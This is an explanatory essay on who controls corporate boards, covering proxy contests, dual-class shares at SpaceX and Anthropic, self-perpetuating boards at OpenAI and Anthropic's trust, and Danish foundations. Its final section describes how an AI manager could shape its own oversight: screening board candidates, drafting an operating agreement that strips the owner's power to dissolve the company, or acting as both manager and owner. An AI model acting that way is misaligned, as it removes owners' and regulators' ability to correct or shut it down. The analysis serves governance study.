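A related change would let management vote the proxies it holds against proposals it left out of its materials. Each shareholder could prevent this by ticking a box, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The change would weaken a recent tactic in which investors threaten to send out their own proxy card with proposals but no director candidates.

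McRitchie, who opposes the plan, objects that the SEC estimated savings of $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. Business groups made a similar complaint about the access rule, which defeated it in 2011. Comments closed on November 20, and McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meetings. In August, before the formal proposal, Alliance Advisors said in its *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) that it expected no final rule before those meetings.

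Proxy advisers, which sell voting recommendations to institutions, are also losing influence. An executive order in December 2025 called for closer scrutiny of them. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, will drop its standard voting policy in 2027, and JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have stopped relying on outside recommendations. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each split their voting between two teams. Both challengers and management now have to persuade more voters separately.

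Texas has tried to regulate the advisers directly through Senate Bill 2337, which would make them disclose when a recommendation rests on nonfinancial factors. Crozier and colleagues report that ISS and Glass Lewis won a preliminary injunction against it. A separate 2025 Texas law lets listed companies limit shareholder proposals to holders of $1 million or 3% of the stock. It does not cover director nominations, but it would matter much more if the SEC abolished Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders submit proposals if they have held $2,000 of stock for three years.

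Companies are also organizing small investors, who mostly support management when they vote at all. ExxonMobil lets them give a standing instruction to vote with the board, and they can choose whether the instruction covers contested elections. Holders of almost 1.2 billion ExxonMobil shares did not vote in 2021, so widespread use of the program could make another challenge to the board considerably harder.

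### Is the power to replace directors a myth?

Bebchuk (2007), in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, found only 118 contests between 1996 and 2005 in which a rival slate offered to run the company better as an independent business. That is about twelve a year across the whole market. He called shareholders' power to replace the board largely a myth and proposed elections at least every two years in which shareholders could put candidates on the company's ballot.

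In *The Many Myths of Lucian Bebchuk*, Lipton and Savitt (2007) replied that Bebchuk's plan would encourage costly contests and wrongly assumed that directors would not do their jobs. Lipton's objections call for some caution because he invented the poison pill and built his career advising boards. An article from the Cato Institute accepted most of Bebchuk's description but doubted that shareholders would benefit from more control. It noted that Berle and Means had described much the same thing in 1932.

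A better reply is that the threat of a contest disciplines boards even when nobody votes. Recent settlements support this. At Fortune Brands, an investor privately nominated a slate and demanded a new succession plan. The company soon backed away from appointing the chief executive it had announced and gave the investor's employee a board seat. Saffari counts 49 chief executives who left within a year of an activist targeting their company, though many of those companies were performing badly, so some of the executives would have left anyway. Directors who face a contest also tend to lose seats on other boards, so they have more at stake personally.

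But settlements show that a few determined investors have power, not that shareholders in general do. The board and the activist agree on the new director in private, and the other shareholders then vote on a slate with no alternative. Activists also pick companies where they expect to make money, often by forcing a sale, so they have little reason to target a board that obeys its chief executive but produces decent returns.

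Bebchuk's claim still holds for replacing a whole board, which only four of the 36 contests in early 2026 attempted, but it is too strong for individual seats. For most large companies, even a contest for individual seats is a remote threat, since only two of the 36 were at companies in the S&P 500.

### A short test for one company

1. **Count the votes.** Let *m* be the percentage of votes that management and its allies hold, *c* the challenger's percentage, and *v* the percentage that everyone else will actually cast. To win a seat in a straight fight, the challenger needs more than ½ + (*m* − *c*)/(2*v*) of those other votes. If the answer is above 1, as it can be where one holder dominates, the challenger can't win.
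2. **Count the seats.** Check how many directors face election this year, and whether they include the ones shareholders would want to remove.
3. **Read the nomination rules.** Note the deadline, and try to complete the required disclosures for an imaginary nominee. Be suspicious if the board tightened the rules after an investor complained.
4. **Look for someone who would pay.** Find holders whose share of a plausible gain would exceed the cost of a contest, and check whether they have ever nominated anyone.
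5. **See what the board did last time.** Find out whether it accepted resignations after failed votes and whether it has ever settled with a challenger.

Campbell Soup's 2018 contest illustrates the first step. *Competing for Votes* (2020) reports that management and the directors controlled 37.1% of the shares and the challenger, Third Point, controlled 9.8%. If all the other holders voted, Third Point needed about 76% of their votes. If a fifth of those holders' shares went unvoted, it needed 82% of the rest. Third Point was unlikely to win a vote, but Campbell gave it two board seats in a settlement that November.

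## Allowing for dual-class shares and controlled companies

Campbell's management and directors needed 37% of the company's shares to make a challenger's victory unlikely. In a company with dual-class shares, a founder can hold the same percentage of the votes with less than 6% of the stock. These companies have classes of common stock with different voting rights, and the public usually buys shares with one vote each while the founders keep shares with ten. Once one holder has more than half the votes, other shareholders normally can't replace a director without that holder's consent.

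### Ten votes a share

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's stock, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) = 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*).

If an executive's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the executive holds a majority of the votes by owning more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. With *k* votes a share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so twenty votes a share would lower it to about 4.8%.

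| Founder's share of the stock | Founder's share of the votes | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 29 |
| 9.1% | 50% | 41 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 46% | 89% | 43 |

The gap between a founder's voting power and ownership is widest when the founder owns about 24% of the stock. If a founder lists a company while owning half of it and then gradually sells, the gap therefore grows for years, provided the shares lose their extra votes when sold. The founder also bears a shrinking share of the cost of bad decisions. A founder who owns 9.1% and has the company spend $10 million on something only he enjoys loses about $910,000 as a shareholder.

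Dual-class share structures have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### The rules a controlled company may skip

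Both exchanges treat a company as controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. This is stricter than the courts' definition of a controlling stockholder, and Musk's 21.9% of Tesla in 2018 would not have met the exchanges' test.

| Requirement | Controlled company, NYSE or Nasdaq |
|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | May skip |
| Independent directors in charge of nominations | May skip |
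| Independent compensation committee | May skip |
| Independent audit committee | Still applies |
| Regular sessions without management | Still applies |

Perkins Coie sets out the Nasdaq exemptions, which cover the choice of directors and the chief executive's pay, where executives have most to gain from a friendly board. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) confirms that both exchanges still require sessions without management. The audit committee must also stay independent, but it doesn't normally decide who runs the company.

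A controlled company can use all, some or none of the exemptions it qualifies for. It has to disclose which ones it uses, so an assessor should read that disclosure before assuming anything about the board. If control ends, the NYSE gives the company a year to reach a majority of independent directors on its board. The company's nominating and compensation committees each need one independent member immediately, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within the year.

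### SpaceX's board

SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, went public on Nasdaq that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote and Class B shares with ten. Leaving out his options, Musk would have about 0.85 billion of the 7.38 billion Class A shares after the offering, and 5.22 billion of the 5.70 billion Class B shares. That is 46% of the stock. His share of the votes is

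(0.85 + 10 × 5.22) / (7.38 + 10 × 5.70) = 82.4%,

which matches the company's own figure. The simple formula gives a higher answer because it assumes that he owns all of the ten-vote shares and no others.

Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned, and they carry a fifth of all the votes. A billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market value targets and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Without the unearned shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

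Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which makes five of the eight. All shareholders elect the other three together, but Musk has a majority in that vote too. He can remove any other director without giving a reason or calling a meeting, by signing a written consent. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from fund overseers who objected that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

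Under Nasdaq's definition, though, SpaceX counts five of its eight directors as independent, so it has the independent majority that the exemption would let it do without. It relies on the exemption for its compensation and nominating committee, whose members are Ehrenpreis and Luke Nosek, whom it counts as independent, and Gracias, whom it does not. The committee will help to set Musk's pay at SpaceX and recommend the company's directors. The judge in the Tesla pay case found that neither Ehrenpreis nor Gracias was independent of Musk.

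All seven of the other directors joined after Musk became chief executive in 2002, so Non-Co-opted Independence is zero. This measure adds little here, because a director who had joined before him would depend on his votes just as much. A proxy contest would not fix this, because under the vote test for a contested seat, a challenger would need about 2.8 times all the votes that Musk doesn't hold.

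Musk could also sell most of his stock and keep control of the board. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them, so the Class B total would shrink as he sold. Other holders have about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than that number, about 3.6% of the company, to elect the five Class B directors and block his own removal. At the $135 offer price in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), that stake would be worth about $64 billion. He would then cast about 22% of the combined votes and could lose the other three seats, but he would still elect five of the eight directors.

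### When the controller is not the chief executive

In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that dual-class shares can solve the problem Berle and Means described, because a controlling shareholder can dismiss a manager who runs the company for his own benefit.

A controlling shareholder can check a company's executives, as happened at the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone's family company, National Amusements, held about 80% of Viacom's votes with roughly 10% of its stock. In 2016 it moved to replace five directors, including the chief executive, Philippe Dauman, who left that August. Scattered shareholders would have struggled to act so quickly. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that boards with a large shareholder paid executives less for luck, which is consistent with large shareholders acting as a check.

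But the argument doesn't fit SpaceX very well, because its controlling shareholder, Elon Musk, is also its chief executive. Musk can discipline the managers below him, and he has historically set the base salary of SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, but nobody can do the same to him. His large stake gives him a strong reason to want SpaceX to succeed, but it doesn't help the board if he is making a mistake and won't admit it.

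An assessor therefore has to find out whether the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to judge. A chief executive who is the controller's son or longtime deputy falls between that case and one where the controller keeps a distance from management. When the controller does keep that distance, the board may be independent of the executives but entirely dependent on the controller. That becomes a problem when the controller wants the company to buy one of his other businesses, because ordinary shareholders then need directors who can refuse him.

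Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, has split these powers in an unusual way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a Nasdaq listing, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share. The co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Anthropic calls itself a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.

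Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. So the founders together own roughly 10%. If their shares had ten votes each, they would hold about 53% of the votes, about what they have now. But each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. They would then own about 2% of the company, and ten-vote shares would give them only about 17% of the votes, while the Class F share would still carry 50.1%.

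Public shareholders will have little say over directors at either company. SpaceX's chief executive can choose every director, while Anthropic's founders can outvote the public only on the minority of seats that the trust doesn't fill. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share follows the public vote. Whether the majority of directors, whom the trust picks, are independent of Anthropic's executives depends on how the trustees get their positions and how freely they use their power.

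### Company value and private benefits

In most companies, shares and votes go together, so researchers can't easily separate their effects. In *Extreme Governance*, Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) got around this by studying dual-class companies. They found that a company's value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. This suggests that a founder's stake helps shareholders but that extra votes on top of it hurt them.

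Companies don't adopt dual-class shares at random, so Gompers and his colleagues also used predictors of dual-class status that should have little to do with later performance, such as whether the company was named after a person when it went public. The estimates were similar in size but less statistically certain.

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined how these companies lose value. As the gap between insiders' voting rights and their ownership widened, chief executives earned more and companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Capital spending also added less to the company's value, and investors valued each dollar of its cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Each result could have another explanation, but together they are fairly convincing evidence that some controlling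 insiders use their position for private benefit.

Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg also cites, are much more favorable to founders. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on extra votes, so the share structure may have had little to do with the difference. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays too long.

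Studies that follow companies for longer help reconcile these results. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tended to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but the premium disappeared within six to nine years and then became a discount. One likely reason is that the founder's special knowledge matters most early on. Another is that founders sell stock as the company ages, which widens the gap that Masulis and colleagues found harmful.

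### Insulation and sunset clauses

Founders want extra votes so they can make investments that take a decade to pay off without losing control of the company after two bad years. Sonnenfeld and Tian cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Sergey Brin and Larry Page at Alphabet, and accuse critics of ignoring what exceptional people can achieve. But those are famous successes, and other founders have used the same protection to stay in control while their companies declined. Still, the higher early valuations of dual-class companies suggest that investors often think the protection is worth having at first.

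A sunset clause can let the protection last until a fixed date, until the founder dies or leaves, or until the founder's stake falls below a set level. The terms at SpaceX and Anthropic are loose by this standard. SpaceX's description of its Class B shares gives no end date, and owners can pass the shares to relatives and certain trusts without losing the ten votes per share. Anthropic's Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The share held by Anthropic's trust has no expiry date.

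Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the argument for a fixed date in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They pointed out that a controller will often keep the extra votes even after they have started to harm the company. If the controller owns a fraction *x* of the stock, giving up the votes would raise the company's value by *V*, and control is worth *B* to the controller personally, then the controller gives them up only if

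*xV* > *B*.

An owner with 10% of the stock would gain $100 million from a change that added $1 billion to the company's value. If he values being in charge more than that, he will keep his votes, and the other shareholders will forgo up to $900 million. He becomes less likely to give up control as his stake shrinks.

In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses. Their valuations were similar soon after listing, but by seven years the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. Few companies in his data had been public that long, and founders who accept a time limit may also treat shareholders better in other ways.

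The main objection to a fixed end date for dual-class shares is that nobody can know at the time of listing when a founder will stop being useful. A deadline might fall in the middle of a promising project, or tempt the founder to sell the company just before it. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend the arrangement, and a founder who is doing well should be able to win that vote. The date matters even where a controller has been a useful check on managers, as at Viacom. Redstone was 93 when his family company moved against Dauman, who argued in court that Redstone no longer had the mental capacity to make such decisions.

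## Judging boards that choose their own successors

Even a founder who controls a company through special shares has to vote those shares to choose directors. Many nonprofits, foundations and trusts have no shareholders or voting members, so their sitting directors elect the new ones. Such boards are called self-perpetuating. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, a body that chooses its own members now picks all or most of the company's directors.

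### How friendly appointments compound

A nonprofit's bylaws usually set the number of directors, the length of their terms and the vote needed to elect them. When a term ends, the other directors decide whether to renew it. Nobody outside the board votes on elections or renewals unless the organization lets outsiders fill seats. At the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, the members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elect the five directors from among themselves.

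The chief executive often suggests candidates and may sit on the board. In 2007 Francie Ostrower of the Urban Institute, an American research group, published a survey of more than 5,000 nonprofits. Boards that valued recruits' friendship with sitting directors were less active in every role except fundraising. Boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in several roles, including financial oversight. The survey doesn't show whether these practices made boards less active, because boards that were already weak may have adopted them.

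A simple calculation shows why executive influence can grow on such a board. Suppose the chief executive effectively picks the new director in a share *e* of vacancies, and in the others the sitting directors choose someone who thinks as they do. If a share *f* of the board is already friendly to the chief executive, the chance that the next recruit is friendly is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is higher than *f* until the whole board is friendly. Let *e* be 0.2, since executives had recommended about a fifth of the new directors in Ferri and colleagues' data. If outsiders who owed the chief executive nothing made all the other choices, about a fifth of the board would end up friendly, but on a self-perpetuating board the share drifts toward 100%.

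The drift is slow, though. A nine-member board that starts with no friendly directors and loses members at random needs about 31 vacancies before half of it is friendly, which takes around twenty years at three vacancies every two years. The drift can speed up once five directors are friendly, because they can outvote the other four on every later appointment.

If the chief executive fills a share *e* of board vacancies with friendly directors and an outside body fills a share *o* with independent ones, the share of friendly directors settles at *e*/(*e* + *o*). When *e* and *o* are both 0.2, friendly directors make up half the board. The calculation assumes that directors filling the other vacancies recruit people like themselves and that friendly recruits stay friendly, so it can suggest which way a board will drift but can't forecast its makeup.

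### Who can intervene

The main outside check on an American charity is the state attorney general, who can sue directors for misusing its assets and ask a court to remove them. Attorneys general have few staff for this work. A 2016 study by researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time state employees overseeing charities nationwide. Attorneys general tend to act when a case involves large sums or a public scandal. In a 2016 settlement with Pennsylvania's attorney general, for instance, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey agreed to limit its board members to ten years.

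Courts are reluctant to replace a charity's directors. In a 1974 case, patients sued the trustees of Sibley Hospital in Washington. Two officers had run the hospital almost alone, and the committees that should have supervised its money had not met for about a decade. The judge ruled that trustees had breached their duties but declined to remove them.

Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their gifts, although someone who creates a charitable trust often can. Elon Musk tried to use this exception against OpenAI, to which he had given about $38 million. In March 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a trust that he could enforce, and refused to block the company's restructuring. She sent his case to a jury in January 2026, but few donors could pay for such a large lawsuit.

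### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the business, began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and *The New York Times* reported that the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

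On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their four votes were a majority of the six-member board but would not have been a majority of nine. Sutskever testified in October 2025, under questioning by Musk's lawyers, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a board's membership can determine whether a chief executive keeps the job.

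The two sides still disagree about whether the dismissal was justified. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. In a memo of about 52 pages to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, publicly rejected Toner's account and called Altman highly forthcoming. Sutskever's testimony also weakened the case for the dismissal. Much of his evidence had come from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

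Altman was back within four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors before his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Besides their loyalty to Altman, the staff had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

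Neither the staff nor the investors had a vote on the board. The directors could legally dismiss Altman and choose their own successors, but they could not run the company without its employees. They agreed to a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who was the only old director to stay. Altman gave up his seat and accepted an investigation, so the new board was a compromise rather than simply his choice.

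The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. These conclusions deserve some weight because the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents. However, Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached them.

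When the review ended, the board reinstated Altman, the chief executive, as a director and added three others. He could again vote on who would join the board that oversaw him.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Other shareholders therefore can't replace the company's board. The foundation's directors still choose their own successors.

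The memorandum also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that, by default, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company's board failed, many of the people with the power to replace it would have to remove themselves. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

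Some members of the OpenAI foundation's board are not also directors of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Their separation from the company's board helps only if they can persuade enough of their colleagues, because the foundation's board as a whole appoints and removes company directors.

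### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, by contrast, gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

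*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. One of the four seats needs an additional approval. The founders' special share normally decides the other three. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

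Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. According to Stokel-Walker, the founders helped to select the first five trustees. Only one of the five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. The founders' direct influence has therefore faded, but each later trustee was elected by a group whose first members the founders helped to select.

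The trustees must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put her there. The notice gives a senior executive a chance to object before the vote, but not the power to block the appointment.

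A trustee can also go on to work for the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee who might want an executive post has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, even without owning stock.

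**Whether the trust uses its power.** A trust with the right to elect a majority of directors can still lack a majority if it leaves a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists only three trust-elected directors as of early October 2026. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally entitled to break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, although there is no public record of a vote that split this way.

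Under the original terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized that power before the company went public. The terms also let Anthropic and groups of large long-term stockholders enforce the trust, so the right to sue the trustees for being too lenient with Anthropic probably belonged to the company or its investors.

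Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also describes a class of shares that goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the employees work for them. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, so an employee vote may be a weak protection for trustees in a dispute with management.

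There is a good argument for some override, because without one, five people with no stake in the company could keep choosing poor directors and equally poor successors, and nobody could stop them. It would be safer to give that power to an independent outsider, such as a court or a public official, than to the company's own management and staff.

If the founders' share lapses, the trust will gain power because no single holder will dominate the other seats. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, with three-year terms.

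| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | Its trustees, after notifying a company committee |
| Company directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake in the company | 26% at the restructuring | None |
| Overlap with the company's board | Many of its directors | None among the four trustees in October 2026 |
| Who can intervene | Attorneys general and courts | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

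Anthropic's trustees are better separated from the company than OpenAI's foundation directors are, but they control fewer seats, and company insiders have more power to change the arrangement. The overlap at OpenAI is probably the more immediate problem for an assessor worried about executive influence, because it affects every decision about the company's board, while Anthropic's override matters only if someone is prepared to use it.

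### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

The best evidence that a self-perpetuating board can oversee a business well comes from Denmark. Foundations control many of the country's largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and most of these foundations choose their own directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's stock and 77% of its votes.

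In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared foundation-owned companies with others in Denmark and found that the foundation-owned ones borrowed less and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, they have about a 60% chance of surviving forty years, compared with 10% for other companies. Some of that gap must be a selection effect, because founders usually leave a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded.

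The same companies also replaced their managers less often. Thomsen and his co-authors interpret this as patience, but a board that had grown too close to its managers would produce the same result. Earlier studies found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, which makes it less likely that their boards commonly protected bad managers, since that should have reduced profits.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) examined why some of these companies do better than others, using data on more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company it owned. Better-run foundations may choose to keep more distance, so the study doesn't prove that separation improves performance, but it bears directly on the overlap at OpenAI.

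A foundation can replace most of a company's board within weeks, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025. After a disagreement with the foundation over how far to renew the board, the company's chair and six other directors announced in October that they would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, then also became the company's chair. Sharing a chair reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful.

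The Danish evidence applies only partly to the AI companies. A government agency supervises Danish foundations and can remove their directors. The foundations also depend on dividends from the companies they own, which gives them a financial reason to want good management that Anthropic's trustees don't have. Profits and survival are also poor measures of success for a body whose main job may be to stop a company from doing something profitable but dangerous.

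### Checks on a self-perpetuating board

An assessor should first trace the chain of appointments by recording who proposed each member, who was on the board at the time, and how they voted. Nine apparently unconnected members may turn out to have been appointed, directly or indirectly, by three people whom the chief executive recruited.

Term limits should be judged together with the chief executive's tenure. They remove directors who have grown too close to management, but each vacancy they create gives the chief executive another chance to influence the choice of a director. In the calculation above, a nine-member board with a strict three-year limit would have three vacancies a year and become half friendly in about ten years instead of twenty. Limits therefore work best where outsiders fill some of the seats, or where the chief executive has a limit too. Annual terms that members can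 renew indefinitely, like those of Anthropic's trustees, do not limit how long a member can serve.

When an outside body such as a university or professional academy appoints some members, this gives no protection if it approves whatever name the chief executive sends. How long seats have stood empty also matters, since an unused power to appoint gives no protection either.

Removal powers can help or harm oversight. If a simple majority can expel a colleague without giving a reason, directors friendly to management can get rid of a critic. Toner has said that Altman tried to push her off OpenAI's board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. It is safer to require a stated reason and a large majority, and to let an outside official or court remove a member for misconduct. The assessor should also look for a waiting period before a former director or trustee can take a job at the company.

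The next question is who finds new members. At a small foundation, the chief executive's office may keep the list of candidates, arrange the interviews and write the briefing notes. The directors can then vote freely, but only on people management has already screened. Directors are much harder for management to influence if they have their own budget, a search firm that reports only to them, and private meetings with candidates.

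## How an AI-run organization could influence its board

AI systems can already keep a list of board candidates and write directors' briefing notes. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most management decisions, whether or not humans hold the formal offices. Some executives want to move in that direction. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Logitech's chief executive called in October 2025 for AI agents in every board meeting. A month later, Sam Altman said he wanted OpenAI to become the first big company run by an AI.

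### Who would oversee an AI manager

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. An AI system could run a Delaware corporation's business, but humans would still sit on the board.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create a type of company without a board, called an "artificial intelligence company". An AI agent would manage the business and a single member would own it. The member could be a living person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company.

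The member would do much of what a board does. It would designate the AI manager, and it could read all the company's records and dissolve the company. It could also change the manager's structure, abilities and training, which is more than any board can do to a human chief executive. The manager would have to keep a signed record of each of its actions.

The member could lose some of these powers through the operating agreement, a contract between the member and the company that can override many of the draft's default rules. The draft bars the agreement from removing a court's power to dissolve the company, but does not protect the member's power to do so. A member who signed an agreement written by the AI manager could apparently give up the right to close the company. The agreement would also set the rules for its own amendment, and the draft does not reserve the power to amend it for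 the member.

An AI system could probably also run the member, the company's owner. One artificial intelligence company can't own another, but no rule in the draft stops an ordinary limited liability company run by software from owning one. The member needs a human representative, but that person could just pass on the software's decisions. The same AI model might then manage the company and act as its only owner.

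A state committee would first have to admit each company to a temporary trial program, and it might well refuse such an arrangement. The committee would have ten voting members, including Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general and chief justice. The secretary of state could suspend a company or order it dissolved. But the committee would not choose the AI manager or approve its ordinary decisions, so it would be more like a regulator than a board. An AI manager would have no formal say in who sat on the committee, which is an advantage over a board that management helps to choose.

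Outsiders would find it hard to check the committee's work, because the bill would exempt many of the records the committee receives from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that legislators had not introduced the bill as of November 19. Spotlight Delaware expects them to introduce it in 2027.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form would make an AI system's conduct traceable and give injured parties an entity to bring claims against. Their enthusiasm warrants some skepticism. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, would run the program, and Nay founded the company helping to design it.

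The plan also has critics. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it. TechSpot also reports that the law professor Andrew Baker thinks the protection for owners is too generous. If the company had enough capital, its owner would generally not have to pay for harm the AI manager caused, except in cases such as fraud, and so would have less reason to supervise the AI closely.

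Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, with or without human shareholders. The bill was before Argentina's Congress in July 2026. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

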